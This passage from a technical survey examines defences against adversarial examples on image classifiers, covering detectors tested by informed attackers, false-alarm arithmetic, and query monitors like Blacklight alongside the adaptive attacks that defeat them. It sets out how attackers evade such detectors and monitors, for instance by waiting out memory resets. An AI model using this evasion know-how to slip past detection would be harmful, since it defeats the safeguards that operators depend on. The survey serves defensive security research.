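The proof also requires a real measure of distance, in which two short steps never add up to a long one. Patches do not meet this requirement, because two small patches in opposite corners of a picture together make a change that no single small patch could make. Unrestricted adversarial examples have no distance limit at all, so the theorem does not show whether detecting them is easy or hard.

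### Detectors tested by informed attackers

Several designers of recent detectors have tested them against attacks that target the detector as well as the classifier. *USAD* (2026), a paper on a statistical detector, gives the attacker full access to both. The attacker maximises the classifier's loss minus the detector's statistic, which favours inputs that fool the classifier without looking suspicious to the detector.

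Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, report detailed results from such a test. They keep the original classifier and train a second network, the verifier, to check its answers:

1. Start the verifier as a copy of the classifier.
2. Search for perturbations that make the classifier give a wrong label and the verifier lose the right one.
3. Train the verifier to give the original label on these inputs, while keeping its answers on clean inputs close to the classifier's.
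4. In use, reject an input if the verifier gives too little probability to the classifier's answer.

They chose a separate threshold for each label so that about 95% of clean inputs would pass. The attackers knew both networks. The results below cover only attacks that had already fooled the classifier. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 contains photographs that are normally larger than those in CIFAR-10.

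| Dataset | L∞ 8/255, caught at 1% false alarms | L∞ 8/255, missed at about 5% false alarms | L2 3.0, missed at about 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.5% | 57.2% | 95.6% |
| SVHN | 24.8% | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | 29.0% | 51.3% | 37.6% |

Older kinds of score, such as the classifier's confidence or the distance from training data, missed 97% to 100% of L∞ attacks when the attacker targeted them directly. The verifier did far better because it was trained on attacked inputs. In one comparison, removing that training raised the share of missed attacks on CIFAR-10 from 53.8% to 99.8%.

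These results are believable by Tramèr's formula. The classifier is wrong on 7.0% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures, and the detector rejects 5.6% of clean pictures and misses 57.2% of attacks, which leaves a robust accuracy of about 30% at 8/255. That is well below the 79% Tramèr gives for the best comparable classifier at half that budget. But it is also below the 44% that Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network achieves at 8/255 without rejecting anything. This last comparison is rough, because the estimate is cautious and the attacks differ, but it gives a defender little reason to prefer this detector to a robust classifier.

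The poor L2 results partly reflect a larger budget. An L2 change of 3.0, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by about 14/255, well beyond the 8/255 used in training. At STL-10's normal size of 96 × 96 pixels, the same change moves each value by less than 5/255, which may explain why the verifier did better on STL-10.

*GraphRectify* (2026), by the same two researchers, adapts a detector built for one network to work on another. They again tested it against attacks that target the classifier and detector together.

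### How a filter limits the attacker

A detector adds a condition to the attacker's problem, which becomes to

maximise L(f(x′), y(x′)) over all x′ in A for which s(x′) ≤ τ.

A filter limits the attacker to inputs that it accepts, which matters most for attackers who had the most freedom. For example, a filter that rejects anything that doesn't resemble a face would force a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone to make something face-like. Random static and crude patterns are far from the training data by almost any measure. They also have no correct label, so the only correct response is to reject them.

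The filter imposes a stealth constraint, as do the guards who watch for suspicious faces. But because the filter is a program, an attacker who can copy or query it may find an input that looks absurd to a person but that the filter scores as ordinary.

Filters that check only for signs of tampering may not detect natural-looking inputs. In a test set attack, where the attacker submits ordinary pictures until the model misclassifies one, such a filter rejects pictures only at its usual false alarm rate. If the model's error rate is 5% and the filter's false alarm rate is 1%, the attacker needs an average of 20.2 attempts instead of 20.

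A detector that rejects inputs on which the model has low confidence could do better, because models often assign lower confidence to their wrong answers. If it rejected half of the ordinary errors, the average would rise to 40 attempts. It would still miss high-confidence errors.

A new picture from a diffusion model falls between these cases because it may contain faint traces of how the attacker made it. *FeatureLens* reports success against visual jailbreaks, which have no norm budget. If that success depends on traces left by the attacker's search, it would not extend to a picture without them.

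### False alarms and repeated attempts

Suppose a website receives a million pictures, 100 of which are attacks, and its detector has a 95% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate. The detector catches 95 attacks but also rejects 9,999 of the 999,900 clean pictures, so only about one alarm in 106 is real. A moderator who spent 30 seconds on each alarm would need about 84 hours to check them all.

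More generally, if a share p of inputs are attacks, d is the detection rate and a is the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)a).

For half of the website's alarms to be real, the detector would have to reject only about one clean picture in 10,500. Tests on a few thousand pictures are too small to measure a rate that low precisely. If the 100 attacks resembled the L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier would catch about 22 of them at a 1% false alarm rate, and it would raise the same 10,000 or so false alarms.

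A detection rate describes a single attempt, but most attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This exceeds one half after 14 attempts and reaches about 92% after 50. With a 99% detection rate, the chance after 50 attempts is still about 39%.

Real attempts are not independent. A near copy of a rejected picture will probably be rejected too, which lowers the attacker's overall chance of success, while an attacker who learns from each rejection can raise it. The calculation also assumes that any picture that passes the detector fools the model.

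The website could ban an account after its first rejected picture, which would leave the attacker with one 5% chance per account. But at a 1% false alarm rate, an honest customer who uploaded 100 pictures would have a 63% chance of losing the account. The same trade-off between missed attacks, false alarms and repeated attempts applies to the filters that companies use to block harmful prompts before they reach a language model.

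### Comparing successive queries

A query monitor compares inputs with one another instead of judging each one alone. Attackers who search by querying usually submit long series of near copies, which ordinary users rarely do. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, designed a monitor that recognises near copies without storing the pictures:

1. Round the colour values coarsely, in steps of 50 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, so that most tiny changes disappear.
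2. Write the picture as one long list of values, and take every run of 20 neighbouring values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,053 such runs.
3. Convert each run into a hash, a number that changes unpredictably if any value in the run changes. The calculation includes a secret value.
4. Keep the 50 hashes that come first in numerical order as the picture's fingerprint.
5. Reject the query if its fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with that of any earlier query.

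Changing one colour value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so a near copy keeps most of the original's fingerprint. Without the secret value, an attacker cannot work out which runs the fingerprint contains. The monitor compares queries from all accounts, so opening a new account does not help.

Li and colleagues tested five attacks on four image datasets. The monitor flagged most attacks within two to seven queries, although it needed up to 48 on average to flag Boundary Attack, which searches more slowly. Fewer than 0.1% of ordinary queries caused a false alarm. When the monitor rejected every query it flagged, no attack finished within 100,000 queries.

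The monitor has to clear its memory from time to time, so an attacker could stop after each rejection and resume after the next reset. With daily resets, the fastest attack would take about three years.

When Li and colleagues raised the permitted perturbation on CIFAR-10 from 0.05 to 0.2, detection of HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack fell from 100% to 40%, while detection of the other three attacks stayed at 100%. Requiring only 15 shared hashes brought detection of Boundary Attack back up to 95%, but left HopSkipJump at 40% and increased the false alarm rate to 0.74%.

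In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) tested Blacklight and three other monitors with attacks that adapt to the monitor's rejections. On every dataset, at least one attack succeeded against each monitor at least 99% of the time. Adapting raised one score-based attack's success rate against Blacklight on ImageNet from 0% to 100%, with an average of 10,551 queries.

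The monitors still made attacks slightly more expensive. At commercial prices of $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, Blacklight added less than a dollar to the cost of a score-based attack on CIFAR-10. It added about $18 to the cost of a targeted attack on ImageNet that used only the model's output labels, which succeeded only half the time. Another monitor bans accounts instead of rejecting queries. Ordinary attacks defeated it with an average of 2 to 21 accounts, depending on the method.

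Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter by raising its similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. This increased false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack they tried still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Against Blacklight combined with a second monitor, the best attack succeeded 95% of the time.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) presents a newer monitor and reports that Feng and colleagues' attack still evades it, but only by adding substantial noise. According to the paper, this defeats the purpose of an adversarial attack. That is true under a stealth constraint, but an attacker with only a payload constraint may not mind the noise.

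A monitor of this kind cannot recognise a series if the attacker submits only one picture, as in a transfer attack. Neither Li and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues test such attacks. A short search can also finish before the monitor has enough queries to compare. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, a version of Square Attack got past Blacklight on 33% of CIFAR-10 pictures, with an average of two queries. The test set attack may take many more queries, but the pictures are unrelated, so a monitor that looks for near copies is unlikely to flag them.

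Li and colleagues suggest combining the monitor with adversarial training to stop transfer attacks. This would make small perturbations harder to transfer, but an attacker with no limit on perturbation size could still submit a single image that neither defence was designed to stop.
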